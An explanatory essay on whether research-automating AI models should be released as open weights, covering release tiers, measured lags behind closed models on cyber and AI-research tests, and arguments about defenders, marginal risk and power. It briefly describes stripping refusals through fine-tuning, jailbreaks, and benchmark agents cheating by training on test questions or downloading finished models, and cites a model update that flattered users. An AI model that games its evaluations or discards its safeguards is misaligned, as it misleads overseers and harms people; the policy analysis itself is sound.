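# Open access to research-automating AI models: what defenders and safety researchers gain, and what attackers gain

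## What does it mean for a research-automating model to be widely available?

A research-automating model is an AI model that can propose, run and interpret experiments with little human help. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models of this kind closed, which means that customers may be able to use them on the company's servers but can't download them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which are months behind the closed ones. Governments, companies and scientists disagree about whether developers should keep publishing open-weight models as these become able to do research. Publishing them would give the same capabilities to people who secure software or prepare for epidemics and to people who want to attack software or start an epidemic.

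### Weights, and what holding them allows

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, which hold what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing.

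A person with a copy can run the model privately, on their own or rented machines, so the developer cannot see what they ask it to do. A hospital can use it on patient records without sending them to another company, and a field station can use it without an internet connection. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to improve its performance in a minority language or at legal drafting, for example.

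Researchers can also inspect the model's internal activity. A model computes a long series of intermediate numbers between receiving a question and answering it, and someone who holds the weights can record, compare and alter these numbers to find out why the model behaves as it does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some safety research needs this direct access, which a company's ordinary interface does not give. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

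People who hold the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and they often add filters, separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. Anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filters off. The refusal training is in the weights themselves, but a short round of fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Casper and colleagues report thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and an unskilled user can download one of those. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data, and they may not notice.

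Users also get round the safeguards on closed models with jailbreaks (prompts written for the purpose), and researchers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the company running a closed model has a chance to spot the abuse and close the account.

Most open-weight releases provide less than open-source software does, though people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it and a licence that permits nearly all uses. Most open-weight releases leave out the training code and data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch, and some have restrictive licences, as Meta's Llama models do. A licence does little to restrain someone who already has the file. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

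### From internal use to open release

Several arrangements are possible between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. For research-automating models, the range can be reduced to roughly five steps, and the developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it.

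| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can monitor its use | Who can update or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | The developer | The developer, for everyone or for a single user |
| Public paid service | Any customer, within the safeguards | The developer | The developer, for everyone or for a single user |
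| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Each holder, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy; nobody for all copies |
| Weights with training code and data | Anyone with suitable hardware, who can also study or repeat the training | Each holder, for their own copy | Each holder, for their own copy; nobody for all copies |

When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders depend on what it chooses to disclose, and even invited inspectors can publish only part of what they see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

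A developer can offer the same model both to the public and to vetted users. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) passing most questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both for 30 days to look for misuse, and it has shown that it can withdraw a model by suspending access to both and later restoring it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this arrangement, with organisations working on security or biomedicine applying for the less restricted version through verification programmes. The developer decides who gets access, but *A Multi-Tiered AI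 Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators decide instead.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer fully withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which had over three million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still share it. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

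Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Waiting is therefore valuable because it keeps both options available, but defenders who need the model in the meantime lose time they cannot recover. Some developers now give vetted users access before publishing the weights. A developer could also lose control of a closed model if someone stole its weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025.

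### What it means to automate research

In most experimental and computational fields, a researcher reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, writes the code or plans the procedure, runs the experiment, and judges whether the result supports the hypothesis and what to try next. To automate these steps, developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a search engine and a programming environment, and running it in a loop so that the result of each action feeds into the next.

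*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs and analyses experiments, drafts a paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. Early systems were fragile. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes what went wrong in four attempts at fully autonomous papers. Among other problems, the agents reported success too soon, drifted from the plan and judged poorly which experiments were worth running.

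By the autumn of 2026, models needed much less human guidance, at least in theoretical work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. The last step, judging results, had become the slow one. Some of the output came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had been on public sale for almost two months, so the capability was not limited to laboratory staff.

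The results of automating research depend on the field. Automated AI research means using models to find better ways of building, training or overseeing other models, and its experiments run on large clusters of chips. It appears to be well under way inside the leading companies. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers also use AI to automate major parts of their safety work. Automated security research means using models to find flaws in software, then repair them or write programs that exploit them. An ordinary computer can often test these findings within minutes. Automated biology means using models to form hypotheses about cells, design proteins and analyze genetic data, but the results eventually require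 work in a physical laboratory.

One general model tends to serve all three, because the steps are much the same and draw on similar skills: reading technical papers, writing code, and keeping a long task on course. Anthropic, the developer of Mythos 5, reports that the model spent more than a week working largely autonomously on genomics. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a new machine-learning model to recognise cells that play the same role in distantly related animals, so the biology project included a small piece of AI research. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. The same weights also excel at finding and exploiting software flaws.

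So the classifiers around the model separate the public's Fable from the defenders' Mythos. Someone who downloaded the weights would get the model's biology, hacking and AI research abilities together. A developer can reduce a model's knowledge of one field by filtering the training data, but Casper and colleagues doubt this would work well where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as they are in attacking and defending computer systems.

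Downloading a model, however, does not supply the computing power to run it at scale. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on an internal model for 88 hours. The agents produced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean, a program that checks every step, and checking it took another 17 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) along the way. One outside estimate is that such a run would cost a paying customer several million to about ten million dollars, and that OpenAI's own computing cost was about one million. A user with free weights would avoid the company's margin but would still have to pay for chips and electricity.

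Tse and colleagues infer from such costs that the risk of misuse for the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The same costs also limit university departments and small governments. They matter much less for running a single agent on a narrow task, and cloud companies rent out the necessary hardware by the hour.

### The two claims

Supporters of open access argue that it lets three groups keep pace with the leading laboratories. Safety researchers outside the companies could study near-frontier models directly and check what developers say about them. Defenders, who protect software, networks and public health, could adapt a model and run it on their own systems without waiting for a company to grant them access. Smaller states could build on published models and depend less on a few foreign firms. Tse and colleagues list all these benefits, and one of the two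 organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes open-weight models itself. But Tse and colleagues say the gains to defenders lower the overall risk only if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers gain access to those models.

Opponents argue that attackers and careless users would gain more than those three groups, and that nobody could undo the release. An attacker with a private copy faces no monitoring or ban, and one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else. The harm can spread beyond the country that allowed the release, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Opponents can still support access for defenders. For the most capable models, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation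 Models* recommends staged release and gated access, which would preserve many of the benefits of openness while the developer keeps the weights.

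## How far behind the closed frontier are the models anyone can download?

Both cases depend partly on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. A long lag gives defenders with early access to closed models more time to prepare, but it leaves researchers who rely on downloads with less capable models. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. These estimates mainly cover hacking skill and general ability, and there is far less evidence on how well open-weight models automate AI research.

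To measure the lag, a tester gives open and closed models the same tasks, looks for the closed model whose scores each open model matches, and counts the months between the two release dates. The result depends on the tasks, what counts as a match, and which closed models the tester can access.

### Cyber skills

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from the preceding months.

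The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The institute rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

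The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best closed models at hacking. The institute's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on this test must have been longer.

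UK AISI had previously found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. UK AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Difficulty sustaining a long plan would hold a model back in research too.

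The open-weight models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which makes up for some unreliability when it is easy to tell which attempt worked.

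The institute did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so its result probably underestimates them slightly. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had recorded. It warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

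The next open-weight model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, put it on sale on 16 July and later published the weights, TechInformed reported. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models finished it six and seven times.

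Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. The paper was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index of several cyber benchmarks compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Open-weight developers followed the April jump, but there is no clear sign that the lag kept shrinking.

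### Overall capability, and why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far a model lags can vary by months depending on the tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which puts it four months behind, but across all subjects it matches only GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind overall, but the British institute later found that on short cyber tasks it matched a closed model only five months older.

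The measured gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the three leading closed models that CAISI tested scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. Developers can train towards public tests, and a test on which every model gets nearly everything right can't separate them anyway. CAISI also wrote a private test, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

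Epoch AI produced the lowest of the main estimates, an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, takes the best open-weight model available on each day, and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

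For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. By the plain scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the error margins overlap widely, so the lenient rule can treat the two models as tied. Epoch AI also warns that its figure probably understates the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

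Any of these methods can give a short estimate of the lag even when the best closed model is well ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to match GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points, to GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released the same month as GLM-5.2, scored 60.

The release of Kimi K3 started an argument about whether any lag remained. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and cited tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website users see) in which Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who considered the usual estimate of six to eight months out of date. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi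 K3*, disagreed and guessed six months, with four as the minimum, partly because Moonshot AI reported all its scores at the model's most expensive setting. The joint British and American results, published a week after the release, favour the longer estimate, at least for hacking.

The main open-weight releases of 2026 for which testers have published results are these:

| Release in 2026 | Model | Developer | What testers found |
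|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 148.2 on the index of Epoch AI |
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.6 on the same index |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.6 on the same index |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About 8 months behind overall (CAISI); 5 months on short cyber tasks (UK AISI) |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 6 months behind overall (CAISI); 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks (UK AISI) |
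| July (weights after the paid service) | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Above GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, well below the best closed models (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| By mid-September | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks (Barry) |

All these models come from China, and the newest are far too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. People who need a model that runs on a consumer graphics card wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that this wait is a year or less.

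### Automating AI research

The best available evidence on AI research comes from a benchmark called PostTrainBench. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets ten hours and one high-end chip to improve a small language model that has learned only to predict text. The goal is to make the model better at tasks such as answering questions and writing code. The agent chooses the training data and method itself, with no starter code or human help. Its score is an average over four small models and seven tests.

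*PostTrainBench* reported that the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the small models' own developers had trained for public use. Agents could already beat those developers on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

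Z.ai reports much higher figures for its newer model in *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's table has gaps, but the most likely reading is that Kimi K3 scored 32.0, Opus 4.8 32.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 36.2 and Fable 5 41.8. Fable 5 came out in June, so GLM-5.3 would be only two or three months behind on this test, a smaller gap than on any of the cyber tests.

That figure is less reliable than the cyber estimates. Z.ai ran the GLM-5.3 test itself and replaced the benchmark's automatic checks for one kind of cheating with an AI inspector, because those checks had flagged honest work. Checks matter here because *PostTrainBench* found agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished model instead of training one. Z.ai's table also leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and a high score from that model would lengthen the lag.

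The task is also a small part of AI research. The models in the test have one to four billion parameters, and the agent has to raise one specified score. A research team also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Open-weight models are close behind in software engineering, which is another part of the job. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult programming projects.

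GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so a group with Z.ai's data and skill could in principle have made the same improvement itself. The lag that testers measure at release may therefore overstate how long a capable group has to wait for a model that good.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public measurements of GLM-5.3's or Kimi K3's time horizon on AI research tasks, how well either model replicates research papers, or how much it speeds up a working research team. A time horizon, which METR and others measure, is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. METR also tried to measure the research speedup from Anthropic's closed models. Z.ai's comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models can clearly do some AI research, but nobody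 has shown how many months they are behind closed models at AI research as a whole.

### What a lag of some months means

How much weaker the open-weight model is depends on how quickly the closed models improve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete half the time. Up to mid-2025, this length doubled every eight months or faster. In February 2026 the institute estimated that it was doubling every 4.7 months, and models have since exceeded that pace.

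If capability doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind is weaker by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four months is a factor of about 1.8, and a lag of seven months is a factor of about 2.8. Suppose the best closed model can now complete tasks that take an expert ten hours:

| Time | Best closed model | Open-weight model, 4 months behind | Open-weight model, 7 months behind |
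|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| After 4.7 months | 20 hours | 11.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| After 9.4 months | 40 hours | 22.2 hours | 14.2 hours |

In the four-month case neither the lag nor the ratio changes, but the difference grows from 4.5 hours to almost 18.

By the same arithmetic, open-weight models' lag may have shrunk in months without shrinking in relative ability, because each month now brings more progress. At a doubling time of eight months, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months was a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. At 4.7 months, the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months is a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. The comparison is rough, since progress in 2025 may have been faster than an eight-month doubling time implies.

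The lag in months matters more than the ratio to a defender worried about a particular attack, because the danger begins when a downloadable model can carry out that attack, however far ahead the closed models are by then. A safety researcher trying to study the most capable systems has more reason to care about the ratio.

Nearly all these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the true lag is longer than the measured one. Selected defenders had Mythos Preview about two months before the public had Fable 5, so counting from the public release shortens the measured lag by about two months. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the full lag is eight months.

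This matters most for AI research, because the companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone outside has access to it. OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, for example, came from an internal model. A researcher using the best open-weight model is therefore further behind the companies' own staff than the lag testers measure against public closed models, and outsiders can't measure how much further.

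## What is the case for letting everyone have them?

Supporters of open release make four main claims: defenders can make better use of a capable model than attackers can, attackers will get the capability whatever any one developer decides, open weights keep a few firms or governments from holding all the power, and public scrutiny makes models safer. Few supporters rely on all four, and some of the claims would justify wide access to closed models just as well as releasing the weights.

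### Defenders outnumber attackers

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's developers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders are better placed to use such models because they far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run the models. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it before release.

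Saxe, too, thinks defenders may gain more from AI than attackers. He argues that skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation by older methods, so a new model adds little to what they can do. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. As evidence, he notes that AI has been able to help with scams and impersonation for a few years without transforming how attackers work.

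These advantages matter only if defenders use them, and Saxe agrees that the outcome depends on who adopts the models, how, and how fast. His list of urgent repairs includes exposed administration pages, missing two-factor login and old software with publicly known flaws. Organisations knew how to fix all of these before AI but often didn't. Defenders are also separate organisations, so a bank's chips don't help a small hospital. Unskilled attackers, who could not break in by older methods, stand to gain more from a capable model than the expert teams Saxe describes. Saxe was also writing on 1 July, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released, when the models attackers could download were weaker.

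Even if Saxe is right about defenders, much of his argument supports wide access to closed models. He wants developers to sell their best security capabilities widely as a monitored service, which attackers will mostly avoid because the company could spot and block them. He separately wants American companies to publish stronger weights because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. If American developers abandon that market, he warns, the Chinese government could indirectly control most of the AI that democratic countries use, including models that run commands on important servers. He accepts that stronger American weights would also help attackers but judges the risk from Chinese control to be much greater, though he doesn't estimate either risk.

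Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, shares the worry about dependence. He sees no prospect of global regulation, so he wants the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills. If it doesn't, he expects defenders to turn to Chinese models. His argument, too, applies equally to closed and open models.

### Attackers will get the capability anyway

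Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues first stated this argument carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If older models can write a scam email as well as a new open-weight model can, the new model's marginal risk for that task is close to zero.

An assessor using the method describes a threat, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what the open model adds to the threat, and asks how hard that addition would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was too thin to show how much open models added to the risk of misuse.

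This method doesn't capture cumulative risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose an unskilled attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding at some attack, and each new open-weight model adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, but after ten releases the chance is 12%, six times what it was at the start.

The open-weight models of summer 2026 show how this could happen. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which was released about a month earlier. An assessor who compared the two would count only those six steps, while one who used the start of the year as the baseline would count both models' gains. A fixed baseline gives a fairer total, but no single developer is responsible for it. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without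 better standards each release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

The argument that someone else will publish a similar model anyway also depends on when that would happen. If a rival would publish an equally capable model in six months, publishing now gives attackers the capability six months early. Defenders could otherwise use those months to repair the flaws the model can find. And if every developer publishes because it expects another to do so soon, the weights come out earlier than if each had waited.

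Saxe thinks nobody can stop the spread of these capabilities, because that would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. But only a handful of companies can train a model near the frontier, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from three Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could change the outcome by itself. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published in July, Uren (2026) described reports that Beijing was considering limiting exports of new open-weight models. He suspected that the period of frequent, highly capable releases was ending.

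Past false alarms make some supporters doubt the warnings altogether. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls similar fears when OpenAI withheld an early language model. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we can't infer much about a model that can break into a network from the harmlessness of one that could barely write a coherent page.

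### Open weights spread power

Customers of a closed model depend on a company that can refuse them, raise its prices or cut them off, and the company depends on its government. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from its users in the same way. For people who fear a controlling company or state, the main attraction of open release is that the developer can't undo it, which is also an objection its opponents raise.

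In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that open weights could determine whether people enter an age of powerful AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He is neutral on whether governments should restrict open weights, and doubts that open release can last.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, takes this worry further. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he notes that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control an entire country. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, he explained how a small lead could become permanent. If every developer's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster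 than exponential, the leader pulls further ahead. Automated AI research could produce such growth, and open weights would help the others keep up by giving them a recent model to build on.

Open weights would help only to a limited extent, because chips are expensive and the leading companies keep some of their models unreleased. Users of open weights also depend on the few companies that publish them. Those companies can stop publishing at any time, although users would keep the models they already had.

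Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, has questioned whether publishing weights makes AI more democratic. In *Democratising AI* (2023), she and her colleagues separate four goals that people often treat as one: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Publishing weights clearly serves the first two. It does much less for the fourth, because a company can decide alone to publish a dangerous model even though everyone else bears the risk.

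In his second essay on the subject, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin expects that where attacking is easier than defending, either catastrophe will be a constant risk or someone will offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Spreading a capability that favours attackers could therefore concentrate power.

### What d/acc favours

Buterin's answer is d/acc, a programme of speeding up technologies that are both defensive and decentralised. It descends from the principle of differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Even if every invention will eventually arrive, the order can change the outcome. For example, the world is safer if it learns to produce vaccines quickly before anyone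 can cheaply design a virus than if it learns to do so after.

In November 2023, Buterin named this literature as a root of d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Bostrom's principle concerns which technologies come first, and Buterin adds a condition about who controls them. He thinks the two are connected because communities that can protect themselves have less need of a powerful central authority. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it leave much power to its cantons.

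Buterin's 2023 essay covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the spread of reliable information. He wants better air filtering, vaccines that people can make locally, more secure operating systems, and ways for people to prove a fact about themselves online without revealing anything else. He also wants much of this work to be open. He describes Balvi, a fund for protection against airborne disease that supports only open-source projects. Unchained quotes him as supporting "a security-focused open-source movement".

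A research-automating model is harder to classify than an air filter, because the same weights can repair software or attack it. Buterin admits that some technologies serve both defence and attack, and he does not call for the release of every general model in either essay. In the second, he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who, in his view, pay too little attention to defence. A supporter of d/acc could therefore welcome one open-weight model and oppose another, depending on whether it helped defenders more than attackers.

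Buterin doesn't rule out restraint either. In 2023 he asked his followers on three platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to have, they would prefer a monopoly over it or a ten-year delay. Large majorities chose the delay every time, whichever monopolist he named.

By January 2025, Buterin had accepted a criticism from people who work on AI safety. They argued that speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, because defensive technology might take decades to build, while very powerful AI might be only a few years away. He responded with two possible ways of slowing the dangerous technologies.

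He prefers legal liability for harm. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what a model does, but some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He therefore also considers liability for developers, for companies that run models as a service, and for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, which would give those owners a strong reason to secure it. One version would favour openness by putting the heaviest duties on developers who keep control of what they build.

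If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large industrial chips would keep running only if they received three signatures every week, each from a different international body. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own military. The scheme would exclude consumer devices, so people could still run small open-weight models at home. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, because within about five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

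He has kept to this view since. In December 2025, Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reported that he preferred such a "pause button" to the moratorium on new data centres that the US senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in April 2026, he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the rival e/acc movement, which wants faster technological progress across the board. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and how open source affects who benefits from it.

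### Public scrutiny, and the comparison with open-source software

Open-source software runs much of the internet, and its supporters say it is secure partly because many people can inspect it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, extends the argument to AI models, writing in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

Open access helps outsiders find some of a model's flaws. They can inspect an open-weight model and publish what they find without the developer's permission, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that its developer never reports.

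But people can't read weights the way they read code. A programmer who finds a bug can often point to the faulty line, propose a replacement and let others check it. A fault in a model usually doesn't correspond to any small set of weights, so a developer has to correct it by training the model further, which may cause new faults elsewhere. Saxe fears Chinese models partly because experts can't check the weights for hidden instructions as they could check code.

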